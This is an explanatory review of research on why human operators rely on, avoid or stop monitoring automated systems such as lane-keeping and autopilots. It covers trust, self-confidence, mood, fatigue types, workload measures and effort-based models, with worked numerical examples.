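# Automation complacency and fatigue: why operators use, avoid or stop watching automated systems

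## What it means to use, avoid and monitor automation

Automation is any system that does all or part of a task that a person would otherwise do. Examples include autopilots, cruise control, and software that flags a suspicious bag or recommends a diagnosis. Almost all automation still needs people to decide when to use it and to notice when it goes wrong, and often the same person does both. Researchers call this person the operator, a term that covers drivers, pilots and control-room staff. Operators sometimes rely on systems that perform badly and sometimes refuse systems that would help them. Fatigue plausibly affects both kinds of error, but researchers disagree about how.

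An ordinary driving situation illustrates most of the problem. After a short night, a driver has been on a straight, nearly empty motorway for two hours. Her car has a system that can keep it in its lane and at a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, and she can switch it on whenever she likes. But the system does not recognise everything that can happen on a road, so she has to keep watching and be ready to steer or brake.

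A driver decides whether to hand over the steering and speed, and then how closely to watch the system. The first decision doesn't determine the second. She might switch the system on because she is tired and then watch it closely because she doesn't trust it, or she might switch it on out of habit and read her messages. Handing over takes one press of a button, which the car can log. But for as long as the system runs, she decides again every few seconds whether to keep watching, and those decisions leave hardly any trace until something goes wrong.

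### Who has to watch the road

For cars, the usual answer comes from the engineering standards body SAE International, whose *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts driving features into six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). The motorway system belongs to Level 2 (partial driving automation). It controls steering and speed together, while the driver looks out for objects and events and supervises the system. SAE International requires this because a Level 2 feature cannot recognise or respond to some events. The driver's duties include both of the decisions above, since she also determines when it is appropriate to engage the system.

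In its chart for a general audience, SAE International (2021) gives this instruction for driving automation up to Level 2: "You must constantly supervise these support features." At Level 3, the user no longer has to supervise but must be ready to take over when the system requests it or the vehicle has an evident fault. At Levels 4 and 5, the user doesn't have to be ready to take over.

The levels describe the role that a design assigns to the driver, including whether she should be watching the road, regardless of what she actually does. A driver who ignores the road while cruise control manages her speed is still the driver under SAE International's definitions. The levels also explain why a takeover, the return of control from the automation to the person, can be harder at Level 2 than the driver expects. The system may not request a takeover, because it may have failed to recognise the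 event that requires one.

### Reliance, misuse and disuse

Reliance means letting automation act or following its advice. In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See distinguish this behaviour from trust, which they define as an attitude. The two usually go together, but a person may trust a system and still leave it off because she has no time to engage it or because engaging it isn't worth the trouble. Lee and See also point out that reliance comes in degrees. The motorway driver, for instance, could hand over her speed and keep the steering. Like most researchers, though, Lee and See write about reliance as either on or off.

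Most of the remaining vocabulary comes from Parasuraman and Riley, who in 1997 distinguished use, misuse, disuse and abuse. They defined use as operators voluntarily turning automation on or off. Misuse (overreliance) is relying on automation more than its performance warrants, and disuse (neglect or underuse) is relying on it less. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate functions without due regard for the effect on human performance, leaving operators with whatever tasks remain. Parasuraman and Riley thought that abuse could promote both misuse and disuse.

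Lee and See give real examples of both errors. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and so lost some of the benefit the controllers could have brought.

To call an operator's choice misuse or disuse is to judge it as well as describe it, and that requires knowing more than whether the system was on. If a tired driver is wandering across her lane and the system holds the lane well, switching it on may be the best thing she can do short of stopping. But switching it on is misuse if she is heading into roadworks where the lane markings disappear. An experiment that shows tired people using automation more therefore doesn't show that they misuse it, unless we also know how well the person and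 the system would each have done.

False alarms are a well-understood cause of disuse. Parasuraman and Riley blame designers who forget the base rate, meaning how often the dangerous condition actually occurs, when they decide how many false alarms to accept in order to avoid misses. For example, suppose a collision warning sounds in 95% of the minutes that contain a real hazard and 2% of the minutes that do not, and that one minute in a thousand contains a hazard. Over 100,000 minutes, the driver hears 95 genuine warnings and 1,998 false ones, so only about one warning in 22 is genuine. She may well switch the system off, and so lose a device that detects 95% of hazards. Whether that counts as disuse depends on how one weighs a missed hazard against a large number of false alarms.

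Parasuraman and Riley named two results of misuse, failures of monitoring and decision biases, and each now has its own term. Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than the situation requires, so that the operator misses its failures or notices them late. The motorway driver is complacent if she looks down for ten seconds while the car edges towards the barrier. Automation bias means following an automated recommendation, or failing to act because there was none, instead of looking for evidence oneself. The driver shows this bias if she takes the exit her navigation system recommends despite a sign marking it closed, or if she doesn't brake because no warning has sounded.

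Complacency means monitoring less than the situation requires, so a missed failure is weak evidence of it unless there is some standard for how much checking was due. A person with twenty displays to check cannot look at them all at once, and will sometimes be looking at the wrong one even if she divides her attention sensibly. The standard is easy to state for Level 2 driving automation, because the driver must supervise constantly, but it can be very hard to state for a control room.

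### Switching it on and agreeing with it

Researchers measure reliance in two main ways. Some give people a system they can turn on or off, and record whether, when and for how long they use it. Others give people an aid that offers advice, and record how often their decisions match the advice. Both groups call what they measure "reliance", although using a system and agreeing with advice are different behaviours.

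When a motorway driver switches on automated steering, she hands over that part of the task for a time, and the demands on her change. A person who receives advice from a system still has to decide each case, and can accept one recommendation and reject the next. Fatigue could easily affect these two kinds of use differently. A tired driver may never get round to switching the system on, while a tired analyst who has to give some answer may accept the system's recommendation.

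Agreement is also harder to interpret, because people can agree with an aid without relying on it. Suppose an aid chooses between two answers and is right 80% of the time, and a person working alone is also right 80% of the time, with unrelated errors. If the person ignores the aid, their answers will still match in 68% of cases (64% where both are right and 4% where both are wrong). If fatigue then cuts the person's accuracy to 60%, agreement falls to 56%. A reader could wrongly conclude that tired people rely less on the aid, even though this person never relied on it. Researchers can guard against this mistake by looking at cases where the aid is wrong, or by comparing people's answers before and after they see its advice.

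In research on alarms, "reliance" often has the narrower meaning of a tendency to take no precautions while the alarm is silent, and acting on an alarm that sounds is called "compliance". Readers therefore need to know which behaviour the researchers recorded to interpret a claim that fatigue raises or lowers reliance.

### Active fatigue, passive fatigue and sleepiness

"Tired", like "reliance", can mean different things. In *Active and passive fatigue states*, Desmond and Hancock (2001) distinguish two kinds of task fatigue. Active fatigue comes from continuous, prolonged adjustment, as in ordinary driving. In *Fatigue States are Multidimensional*, Saxby, Matthews and colleagues (2007) cite an estimate of more than 1,000 changes of acceleration in an hour of interstate driving and about as many steering adjustments, or roughly one action every two seconds. Passive fatigue comes from monitoring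 a system that requires few or no responses. Desmond and Hancock describe it as developing over hours of "doing what appears to be nothing at all".

Desmond and Hancock's main claim was that full or partial automation changes a driver's fatigue from active to passive. If they are right, a system that relieves a motorway driver of active fatigue exposes her to passive fatigue, and a designer who counts only the steering movements saved will miss this effect. The time scale is open to question. Desmond and Hancock wrote of hours, but Saxby and colleagues saw engagement drop within the first ten minutes of an automated simulator drive.

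Manual driving can also cause passive fatigue, so the distinction between active and passive fatigue does not exactly match the one between manual and automated driving. A straight, empty motorway demands little even of a driver with both hands on the wheel, so the driver in the example may already be developing passive fatigue before she presses the button.

Sleepiness is the drive to sleep that comes from sleep loss or the time of day, and a person can have it before starting the task. Chong and Baldwin (2021), in *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue*, treat it as a third dimension of fatigue with its own biology. A nurse driving home from a night shift can be dangerously sleepy in the first five minutes, while somebody who slept well can be passively fatigued at eleven in the morning. The motorway driver, after a short night and two dull hours, probably has some of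 both. This mixture is realistic, but in an experiment nobody could tell which condition caused her behaviour.

The effects of monotony and sleepiness are also hard to separate. People get worse at detecting rare signals the longer they keep watch, a decline researchers call the vigilance decrement. Chong and Baldwin note that people in this state are vulnerable to both drowsiness and distraction.

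### How researchers measure fatigue and workload

Much of the evidence comes from questionnaires about how people feel. The Dundee Stress State Questionnaire (DSSQ) has 96 items, which people usually answer before and after a task. Saxby and colleagues describe three broad factors behind the answers. Task engagement combines energy, motivation and concentration. Distress combines tension, unpleasant mood and low confidence and control. Worry covers self-focused attention, self-esteem and intrusive thoughts. Scores are in standard deviation units, so a change of −1 on engagement is about the drop from a typical person to someone at the 16th percentile.

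Unlike a single question about tiredness, the questionnaire should distinguish active from passive fatigue, because the two should affect people's answers differently. Saxby and colleagues predicted that a drive that overtaxed people would cause more distress, and that one that gave them nothing to do would make them less engaged.

Workload, the mental demand that a task places on a person, has its own standard instrument, the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After a task the person rates six things from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance (where a high number means doing badly), effort and frustration. In the original procedure she then goes through all 15 possible pairs of scales and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to her workload. The number of times she picks a scale, from 0 to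 5, becomes its weight $w_i$, and the overall score is

$$\text{TLX} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{i=1}^{6} w_i r_i$$

where $r_i$ is her rating on scale $i$. Many researchers skip the weights and take a plain average.

An average can hide the most important differences between two people's workloads. A bored monitor might give ratings of 30, 5, 10, 35, 60 and 70, in the order above, and a busy driver might give 55, 40, 35, 20, 50 and 10. Both score 35 on the unweighted index, but the monitor is frustrated and forcing herself to pay attention, while the driver is doing a moderately demanding job with little frustration.

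Self-report has other weaknesses. Questionnaires given before and after a drive can't show when during the drive a change occurred, and stopping people partway through to ask them would interrupt the monotony being studied. Saxby and colleagues avoided this problem by giving separate groups drives of different lengths. Lapses of attention are harder to study through self-report, because people don't know their attention has drifted until they notice, and noticing ends the lapse.

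The results of a fatigue questionnaire also depend on which questions it includes. Saxby and colleagues point out that if every item concerns some form of tiredness, the analysis will tend to find one general factor, which makes fatigue look like a single thing. They built a new questionnaire for drivers with a wider range of items and found seven factors, including boredom, muscular fatigue and confusion. But sleepiness and low energy still fell into a single scale, which they labelled tiredness. Even this questionnaire therefore does not cleanly separate the drive to sleep from the low energy that a dull task produces, although the two have different causes.

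Physical measures help somewhat. Pupil size, for example, tracks arousal without requiring people to describe how they feel, but Chong and Baldwin concede that researchers do not yet fully understand the mechanism.

### Two disputes

The motorway driver's two decisions correspond to two disagreements. One is about whether fatigue makes people rely on automation more or less. Automation saves effort, so one would expect tired people to hand over more. But the choice may depend less on effort than on how much the driver trusts the system, how well she thinks she can drive, and her mood, and fatigue could shift any of these in either direction. Handing over also takes a little effort, so a tired driver may just carry on with what she is already doing.

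The other disagreement is over why people who are supposed to be monitoring miss failures. One explanation is that they turn their attention to other tasks and stop checking the system because it has worked well so far. Another is that they have lost the alertness that monitoring needs, so they respond late or not at all even to a failure they are looking at. If misplaced attention is to blame, a fresh driver with something else to look at should also miss failures, and her gaze should be away from the road when she does. Misses caused by lost alertness should instead increase with time on a monotonous drive, even among drivers who have no other task and keep their eyes on the road.

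## The view that people choose by trust, self-confidence and mood

Lee and See argue that when a system is too complex to understand fully, people let their trust in it guide them. Few drivers, for example, know how their car's lane-keeping system works, yet they have to decide whether to use it. Their choice also depends on how confident they are in their own driving. On this view, people hand over a task when they trust the machine more than they trust themselves. A driver may therefore use a system she thinks little of if she thinks even less of her own driving, or keep steering despite thinking the system is good because she thinks she is better.

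This view explains a lot with few assumptions. Two people can treat the same system differently because they rate it, or themselves, differently. Misuse and disuse can follow even when people act sensibly on their beliefs, since someone who overrates a system will use it too much and someone who underrates it will use it too little. If the view is right, fatigue can change people's use of automation only by changing what they believe about the machine or themselves, or how they feel about it.

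### Lee and Moray's experiments

The classic evidence comes from experiments that John Lee and Neville Moray published in 1992 and 1994, using a simulated plant for pasteurising orange juice. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes the procedure. Participants ran the plant for two hours a day over three days. They could control each of its three subsystems by hand or leave it to the automation, and could easily switch between the two. Every so often one subsystem failed, whether a person or the automation was controlling it. Participants also answered questions about how much they trusted the automation and how confident they were of running the plant by hand. Lee and Moray could therefore compare these answers with how participants ran the plant, which measures reliance more directly than agreement with advice does.

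Lee's (1992) dissertation under Moray, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, reported four experiments of this kind. In the first, both temporary and lasting faults changed trust gradually over several trials. In the second, a model based on trust, self-confidence and each operator's personal bias accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in how much people used the three automatic controllers. The same kind of model worked in the third experiment, where the faults were different.

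Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators’ Reliance on Automation*, summarise what Lee and Moray's 1994 model contains. The use of automatic control depends on the difference between trust and self-confidence, on how much the operator was already using it, and on the operator's bias. One can write this as

$$A_t = \phi A_{t-1} + \beta\,(T_t - C_t) + \gamma B + e_t$$

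where $A_t$ is the share of trial $t$ that the operator spends in automatic control, $T_t$ is trust, $C_t$ is self-confidence, $B$ is the operator's bias and $e_t$ is whatever the model leaves unexplained. The first term is the pull of past use. If $\phi$ is large, people mostly carry on as they were, and a change in trust takes time to show up in what they do.

Operators usually used the automation for a whole trial or not at all, so an S-shaped (logit) curve describes how its use depends on trust and self-confidence slightly better than a straight line does. A small change in trust or self-confidence can switch a person between manual and automatic control when the two are nearly equal, but makes little difference when they are far apart.

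The model explains up to 86.5% of the variance, but this supports the whole model much better than it supports the difference between trust and self-confidence, which matters most to the view that reliance follows belief. Dzindolet and colleagues, going over the same experiments, emphasise that participants who had assigned a subsystem to manual or automatic control rarely changed it during that session, even after a failure. Some people were prone to manual control and others to automation. When behaviour is this stable, a model that includes a person's bias and previous choice will predict well even if trust contributes rather little.

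### Why people switch late

A made-up example shows how belief can change before behaviour does. Suppose an operator rates her trust in an automatic pump at 7 out of 10 and her confidence in running it by hand at 5. The difference is +2, so she leaves the pump on automatic. Then a lasting fault develops that will eventually lower her trust to 4, making the difference −1 and favouring manual control. Suppose also that her trust moves only half of the remaining distance towards 4 on each trial, and that she switches to manual only when her confidence exceeds her trust by more than half a point.

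| Trial | Trust | Trust minus self-confidence | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 7 | +2 | Automatic |
| 1 | 5.5 | +0.5 | Automatic |
| 2 | 4.75 | −0.25 | Automatic |
| 3 | 4.375 | −0.625 | Manual |

On the second trial, she already trusts herself more than the pump but still hasn't taken over. Someone who saw only her ratings and behaviour on that trial might conclude that trust didn't affect her choice.

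Gao and Lee built a model with both of these delays in it. Trust moves part of the way towards the operator's latest belief about the automation's capability, self-confidence does the same for manual control, and the operator changes over only when the difference between them passes a threshold:

$$T_n = (1-s)\,T_{n-1} + s\,B_n + \varepsilon_n$$

Here $B_n$ is the operator's current belief about what the automation can do, and $\varepsilon_n$ is random variation. $s$ is the share of the distance that trust covers in one step, which was one half in the example. An operator using automatic control switches to manual when trust minus self-confidence falls below $-\theta$, and an operator using manual control switches to automatic when that difference rises above $+\theta$.

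Gao and Lee tested the model on data that Katrina See had collected in 2002 from 24 people running another simulated pasteurisation plant. Each trial lasted four minutes and began in automatic control, which the operator could disengage at any time. Over ten trials, faults in either the automatic or the manual control became steadily worse. Some operators heard continuous sound that varied with the state of the plant, and others heard meaningless noise. The model accounted for 74% to 79% of the variance in reliance across the four conditions. To fit the data, Gao and Lee had to assume that at each step operators with the meaningful sound closed half the gap between their belief and the automation's true capability, while those with noise closed only a tenth.

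Gao and Lee chose several of these values by searching for ones that fitted, so the percentages measure fit to existing data and don't test the model's predictions. They concede that the model needs testing on other tasks. Their results from varying one setting at a time are more informative. The fit was 79% in the condition they used for this, and it hardly changed, at 77%, when they let trust follow the latest belief with no lag of its own. When they removed the threshold, the fit fell to 6%, because simulated operators kept swapping between manual and automatic control and real ones did not. A very high threshold fitted just as badly, because the simulated operators then never switched. In these data, at least, people seem to have kept to their earlier choice mostly because they were reluctant to switch for a small advantage, and only slightly because they were reluctant to revise their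 trust.

Switching off an automated system can also stop people from learning how well it works. An air traffic controller can see how well a radar is working even while she ignores what it shows, but someone has to use a photocopier's sorter to see how well it sorts. When Gao and Lee simulated an automated system that failed and then recovered, operators who could observe it throughout went back to it sooner than operators who could observe it only by using it. Gao and Lee suggest that this difference may explain why trust recovered quickly after failures in some experiments and never fully recovered in others. Drivers, too, have to use lane-keeping to see how well it works. A driver who switches it off after one alarming swerve will get no evidence that a software update has fixed it, so she can go on avoiding it for years because of that one swerve.

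In this model, whether a tired driver relies more on automation depends on whether she notices that her driving has got worse. If she notices herself wandering across the lane, her confidence in her own driving should fall, and she should become more willing to let the car drive. If fatigue also makes her worse at noticing, her confidence will stay the same while her driving deteriorates, and she will keep steering when the car would do it better.

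### People who reject a better aid

Dzindolet and colleagues found that showing people that a machine performs better than they do often isn't enough to make them use it. This suggests that people don't choose simply by comparing the machine's ability with their own.

In their experiments, students viewed about 200 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, an American army post, for about three-quarters of a second each. About half the slides contained one soldier, more or less camouflaged, and students had to say whether he was there. A computer routine called a contrast detector also classified each slide, but students saw its result only after recording their own answer and how confident they were in it. At the end, some students learned how many errors they and the detector had each made. They then chose whether to be paid for their own decisions or the detector's, at 50 cents in cafeteria coupons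 for each correct decision in ten randomly chosen trials. Among students who had just learned that the detector had done far better than they had, 81% chose their own decisions. Dzindolet and colleagues also cite a related experiment in which 67% ignored an aid that had made half as many errors as they had.

Little money was at stake. If a student got 80% of slides right and the detector 90%, choosing herself would cost her 50 cents on average. She might happily pay that to back her own judgement, in which case we learn little from the experiment about what a radiologist would do with a patient's scan. But the result is still some evidence against the view that people use the machine whenever they believe it is better, because these students could see the scores. When they explained their choice in writing, 23% of those who had rejected the detector said they trusted it less than they trusted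 themselves. Some may have doubted that the past scores would hold for the next ten slides. Most gave other reasons, although people's accounts of why they made a choice are not very reliable.

Timing made a large difference. In a similar experiment, students saw the detector's verdict before they answered. Dzindolet and colleagues told different groups that the detector was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time. Whichever figure they were given, students made more errors when the detector was wrong (27% of their answers) than when it was right (13%). Students who ignored the detector would have erred about equally often in both cases, unless the slides it got wrong were also harder for people, so the verdicts probably influenced their answers. The researchers concluded that seeing the aid's answer first leads to misuse, while seeing it afterwards leads to disuse.

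That conclusion is a little too simple. Students were still right on 73% of the slides that the detector got wrong, so they did not just copy its answers. Whether misuse or disuse appears to be the bigger problem also depends on whether one compares rates or totals. At those average rates, students judging 200 slides with a detector that is right 90% of the time would make about 5 errors by following it when it was wrong and about 23 by contradicting it when it was right. The two experiments also measured different behaviour, since students in one answered slide by slide with advice in view, while those in the other made a single choice about whose past decisions to bet on. Some of the difference in results may come from that rather than from the order in which students saw things.

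Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, found that students at first expected an aid to be reliable, but came to distrust even a good one after seeing it make errors. When the researchers explained why the aid might err, students trusted it more and relied on it more. This fits the view well, since trust and reliance rose together. But the explanation had this effect even when the aid did not deserve the trust, so it could correct disuse in one person and cause misuse in another. Dzindolet and colleagues also report a simpler remedy for the disuse that false alarms cause, which is to publicise how trustworthy the alarm is. This made people less inclined to ignore it.

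### Mood

Trust has an emotional side, so a person's mood might affect her use of automation even if she learns nothing new about the machine. Gao and Lee note that people react emotionally to a risk as well as evaluating it, and that these reactions depend on how vividly they can imagine the consequences. A driver who has just heard about a crash may switch off her lane-keeping without changing her estimate of how often it fails.

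*Accounting for the human in cyberspace* (Stokes, Lyons and colleagues, 2010) examined how mood affects trust in automation. The following year, the psychologist Stephanie Merritt linked mood to reliance as well. She showed people video clips chosen to put them in a good or bad mood, then had them screen X-ray images with the help of a fictitious automated system. At five points she measured how much they trusted and liked the system, how accurate they thought it and they themselves were, and how much they relied on it. Happier people trusted and liked the system more throughout. Early in the task, liking was the only one of these measures that significantly predicted reliance, but later trust predicted it too.

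In Merritt's experiment, people's feelings about the system predicted how much they relied on it, as the view holds. But their estimates of the system's accuracy and of their own had no significant direct effect on reliance at any point. This undermines the view's central claim, that people decide by comparing the two estimates, although the estimates could still have affected reliance indirectly, through trust. Merritt induced the moods but only measured the liking, so her experiment gives better evidence that mood changes how people feel about a system than that those feelings change what people do with it. People who were already inclined to go along with the system may also have reported liking it.

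In *Emotional Tides in the Sea of Automation*, a dissertation that Merritt supervised, Shirase (2026) again used X-ray screening, this time to study happiness, interest, anger, sadness and fear. She induced some of these emotions but found no significant relationship between emotion and trust in the aid or reliance on it. This doesn't prove that mood has no effect, and separating the effects of different emotions may need a more sensitive design. But the task was close to the one in Merritt's experiment, so a large, dependable effect of happiness ought to have appeared again.

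Most experiments with other machines measured only trust. In *Happiness and high reliability develop affective trust in in-vehicle agents*, 48 students spent 12 minutes on a writing task meant to make them happy, angry or neutral, then rode in a simulated Level 3 car with humanoid robots as guides. The happy students developed more affective trust, which is the part of trust that rests on feeling. In an experiment described in Stanford News' *Stanford researchers study trust in autonomous products*, participants looked at pictures that put them in a good, bad or neutral mood, then asked a smart speaker ten set questions. Mood made no difference to trust among people who found the answers unsatisfactory, but good and bad moods both raised trust among people whose expectations the speaker had met. If that is right, a bad mood doesn't always make people trust machines less.

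Mood sometimes changes what people say about an automated system, but there is little evidence that it changes how much they rely on it, and even less evidence for tired people. In all of these studies, the researchers induced a mood using a film clip, a picture or a piece of writing that had nothing to do with the task. A driver who is fed up with driving is distressed by the task itself, and automation can take over part of that task. She might turn it on because she feels bad, even if feeling bad makes her trust the car less.

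### Stable differences between people

Some people seem to be inclined towards or against automation from the start. In Lee's third experiment, the personal biases in the model matched operators' general attitudes to automation. Shirase found that propensity to trust, a stable trait, strongly predicted people's initial trust in the X-ray aid, although the emotions she induced did not.

The best-known questionnaire in this area is the complacency-potential rating scale, which Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman published in 1993. It measures people's attitudes to automation to identify those prone to over-rely on it. Dzindolet and colleagues suggest that it might have identified which of Lee and Moray's participants would favour automatic control. However, a high score indicates only a potential for complacency, since someone who views autopilots favourably may still check one carefully.

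Gao and Lee point out that a small initial difference in people's readiness to trust may have a substantial effect if it decides whether they use the automation at all. A mild sceptic who never turns a system on never finds out that it works. After a month, that person may trust it much less than a mild enthusiast who has used it every day, and little of the difference would come from personality.

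### When belief and behaviour come apart

Dzindolet and her co-workers later compared automated aids with human ones in experiments with nearly 275 students. The students said they favoured automated aids, but in their actual decisions they were more likely to reject them than human aids.

Other researchers have found that belief and behaviour change together. *The dynamics of trust* reports a simulated process-control experiment in which participants shared the work with automation or with what they took to be a human partner. Greater trust went with handing over more of the work in both cases, and the link was stronger with automation. These results probably differ from those at Fort Sill because the participants had different tasks. An operator who runs a plant for hours repeatedly makes the same choice and sees the consequences, so her trust and habits have time to align. The students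 who viewed the Fort Sill slides made their own judgements, which they could take pride in, and then had to say whose were better.

How people come to trust a machine is also less settled than the classic experiments suggested. Muir and Moray concluded in 1996, also from a simulated pasteuriser, that trust is based first on faith, then on dependability, and finally on predictability. Lee, Yamani and colleagues repeated the procedure with undergraduates in *Revisiting human-machine trust* (2021) and found that dependability, not faith, best predicted overall trust. The replication did not test the claim that people compare trust with self-confidence, but its result is a reason to be cautious about any one account of where trust ratings come from.

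Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2002) sort these cases into three kinds in *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*. An operator may not realise that she can choose between manual and automatic control. She may know she has a choice but misjudge how well one of the options would serve her. Or she may judge both correctly and knowingly choose the worse one. The view that reliance follows belief explains misjudgement well, and better information should correct it. It is much less able to explain why the student who knows the detector's score bets on herself, or why the operator who no longer trusts the pump leaves it on automatic. The operator may think that switching to manual is more trouble than it's worth.

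Trust also affects what people do after they hand over control to automation. In Lee's fourth experiment, operators monitored automation more often when they didn't trust it. Two people who both have the automation on can therefore differ sharply in how likely they are to catch its next fault.

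## The view that people use automation to save effort

Some researchers think effort explains much of how people use automation, including why an operator might leave a pump on automatic after she has stopped trusting it. On this view, people hand over a task when that takes less effort than carrying on themselves. The gap between trust and self-confidence still matters, because correcting a machine's mistakes also takes effort, but it isn't the only factor. For example, most people add 17 and 25 in their heads even if they trust a calculator more than themselves, because using one is more trouble.

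Using automation takes effort too, though, so it doesn't follow that busy or tired people will use it more.

### Hockey's model of effort

In 1997, the psychologist Robert Hockey set out the compensatory control model, an influential account of how people ration effort. *Hybrid framework of fatigue* (Borghetti, Curley and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. A person starts with a goal, such as keeping her car within 20 centimetres of the middle of the lane. She compares the car's position with that goal and corrects small errors. If the skill is well practised, this takes almost no effort.

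If a crosswind makes the car wander by 40 centimetres, routine corrections are no longer enough, and a process that Hockey calls the effort monitor detects the shortfall. The driver can then close the gap between her goal and her performance in two ways. She can try harder, which brings the car back to within 20 centimetres but puts her under strain, meaning that she feels tense and uncomfortable and her body is more aroused. Or she can lower her goal to 40 centimetres, which avoids the strain but leaves her driving worse. Researchers often call this disengagement.

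Performance on the main task can therefore be a poor guide to how a person is coping. *Cognitive Resilience to Psychological Stress in Military Personnel* describes Hockey's "latent decrements", losses that appear outside the main task. A driver working hard to hold her lane may stop checking her mirrors or snap at her passengers, but anyone who measured only her steering would think she was fine.

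A third option is to use automation to reduce the demand. If the car holds the lane in a crosswind, the driver can keep her original goal without the strain. She can also use automation to lower her goal, for example by accepting a system's recommendations without checking them.

Lin (2017), in *The Impact of Automation and Stress on Human Performance in UAV Operation*, predicts from Hockey's model that tired people may rely on automation more, because fatigue lowers their standards. But Lin also considers the possibility that they will instead ignore a system that seems unreliable, because they won't make the effort to evaluate it. The model fits both outcomes. Borghetti and colleagues add that it leaves unclear how the effects of fatigue build up over time. According to *Quantifying the Motivational Effects of Cognitive Fatigue Through Effort-Based Decision Making*, researchers still disagree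 about whether fatigue reduces people's mental resources or only their willingness to use them.

### What automation costs to use

To use automation, a person has to decide whether it is worth using, switch it on and perhaps program it, watch it while it runs, and check what it produces. The effort of deciding whether to use it, which researchers call cognitive overhead, is easy to overlook. Dzindolet and colleagues include it in their framework of automation use, along with fatigue and the difficulty of the task.

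Some invented numbers show how these costs interact. Suppose that driving manually costs 5 units of effort a minute, monitoring the automation costs 2, and deciding to use it and switching it on cost 6 altogether. Each minute of automation saves 3 units, so the driver recovers the 6 units after two minutes. On a shorter stretch of road, she would save effort by driving manually. In general, if $m$ is the cost per minute of manual control, $w$ the cost per minute of watching and $S$ the cost of starting, automation begins to pay after

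$$t^* = \frac{S}{m-w}$$

minutes, provided that watching is less work than doing. If the system needs closer watching, at 4 units a minute, it saves only 1 unit a minute and takes six minutes to pay.

Fatigue could raise any of these costs. The table shows what happens if it multiplies some or all of them by 1.5.

| What fatigue makes harder | Manual control, per minute | Monitoring, per minute | Switching on | Automation pays after |
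|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 2 | 6 | 2 minutes |
| Everything | 7.5 | 3 | 9 | 2 minutes |
| Only manual control | 7.5 | 2 | 6 | 1.1 minutes |
| Only monitoring | 5 | 3 | 6 | 3 minutes |
| Only switching on | 5 | 2 | 9 | 3 minutes |

If fatigue makes every task harder in the same proportion, the break-even time doesn't change. To predict whether a tired driver will use automation more, one has to know what kind of work has become harder for her and whether the automation removes it. A driver worn out by two hours of steering in heavy traffic might hand over to the automation sooner than usual, while one worn out by two hours of watching an automated system might prefer to steer.

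Fatigue increases the total saving even when the break-even time stays at two minutes. Over ten minutes, automation saves the fresh driver 24 units of effort and the tired driver 36. If a driver dislikes the system and will put up with it only to save at least 30 units, she will use it only when she is tired, provided that fatigue doesn't also increase her dislike.

Advice is different, because it may not replace any work. Suppose a radiologist has to examine every scan herself and then compare her conclusion with a computer's. If examining scans takes 5 units of effort a minute and the comparison takes 1, she uses 6 units a minute with the aid and 5 without it. However long she works, the aid never saves her effort, although it may well make her more accurate. She can save effort only by examining the scans less carefully because the computer has looked at them, which is automation bias.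 Similarly, a driver saves the most effort if she switches on the automatic steering and doesn't watch it. People who are trying to save effort therefore have a reason to neglect monitoring as well as to hand over the task.

### When the best choice is to leave the autopilot off

Setting up an automated aid can take more effort than the aid saves, even when it works well. In *Modeling Strategic Behavior in Human-Automation Interaction*, Kirlik (1991) gives the example of a computer that multiplies millions of times faster than a person, but that nobody would program just to multiply 28 by 34.

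Kirlik tried to explain why people had not used an autopilot as its designers expected. In a half-hour simulated mission, each person piloted a scout helicopter over partly forested country, looking for cargo and enemy craft. They also commanded four other helicopters by typing instructions, which took 5 to 15 seconds each time. If left uncontrolled while they typed, the scout coasted to a stop. The autopilot could keep it moving, but only at 75% of its top speed, and used more fuel than a good manual pilot. So the designers expected people to fly manually, engage the autopilot before typing, and take over again afterwards.

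None of the five people who worked alone made a habit of turning on the autopilot to type. Two used it almost all the time and one almost never used it. The other two switched between modes, but were no more likely to have the autopilot on while typing than at other times. To engage it, they had to choose a destination on a map and press a button, which took 5 to 10 seconds, so a person could spend 10 seconds preparing for 5 seconds of typing. Some of the messages were also urgent, and a delay made it more likely that one of the other helicopters would be lost for the rest of the mission.

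To see whether these people had chosen badly, Kirlik calculated the best strategy under various conditions. In his model, a typing session lasts 10 seconds on average, with an average of 40 seconds between sessions. The scout earns 1 unit a second on autopilot. Under manual control it earns $M$ units a second, but nothing while the person is typing. Engaging the autopilot takes $e$ seconds, during which the scout earns nothing and each second of delay to a message subtracts $P$ units. Disengaging it takes one second.

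Kirlik solved the model as a Markov decision process, a standard method for finding the best action in each situation when chance determines how long the situation lasts. But a simple average over one cycle of flying and typing gives nearly the same answers. Constant autopilot earns 1 unit a second. Constant manual control earns $40M/50$, because the person is flying for only 40 seconds out of every 50. The designers' strategy earns

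$$\frac{40M + 10 - Pe}{51 + e}$$

For a person who flies 40% better than the autopilot ($M = 1.4$), the three strategies compare as follows.

| Seconds to engage | Cost of delaying a message | Always autopilot | Always manual | Autopilot only while typing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.12 | 1.27 |
| 10 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.12 | 1.08 |
| 1 | 5 | 1.00 | 1.12 | 1.17 |
| 10 | 5 | 1.00 | 1.12 | 0.26 |

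The designers' strategy is best if the autopilot takes one second to engage. If it takes ten, this person does better to fly manually throughout, even when messages can wait. The designers' strategy works very badly with that delay when messages can't wait. Kirlik found that with the highest penalty he tried, their strategy could be best only if the autopilot engaged in a second or less. A person who flew no better than the autopilot should have left it on all the time. The three people who stuck to one mode may therefore have chosen sensibly. Kirlik suspected that the two who switched were flying manually when they needed precision, because the map cursor was too coarse to send the autopilot to an exact spot.

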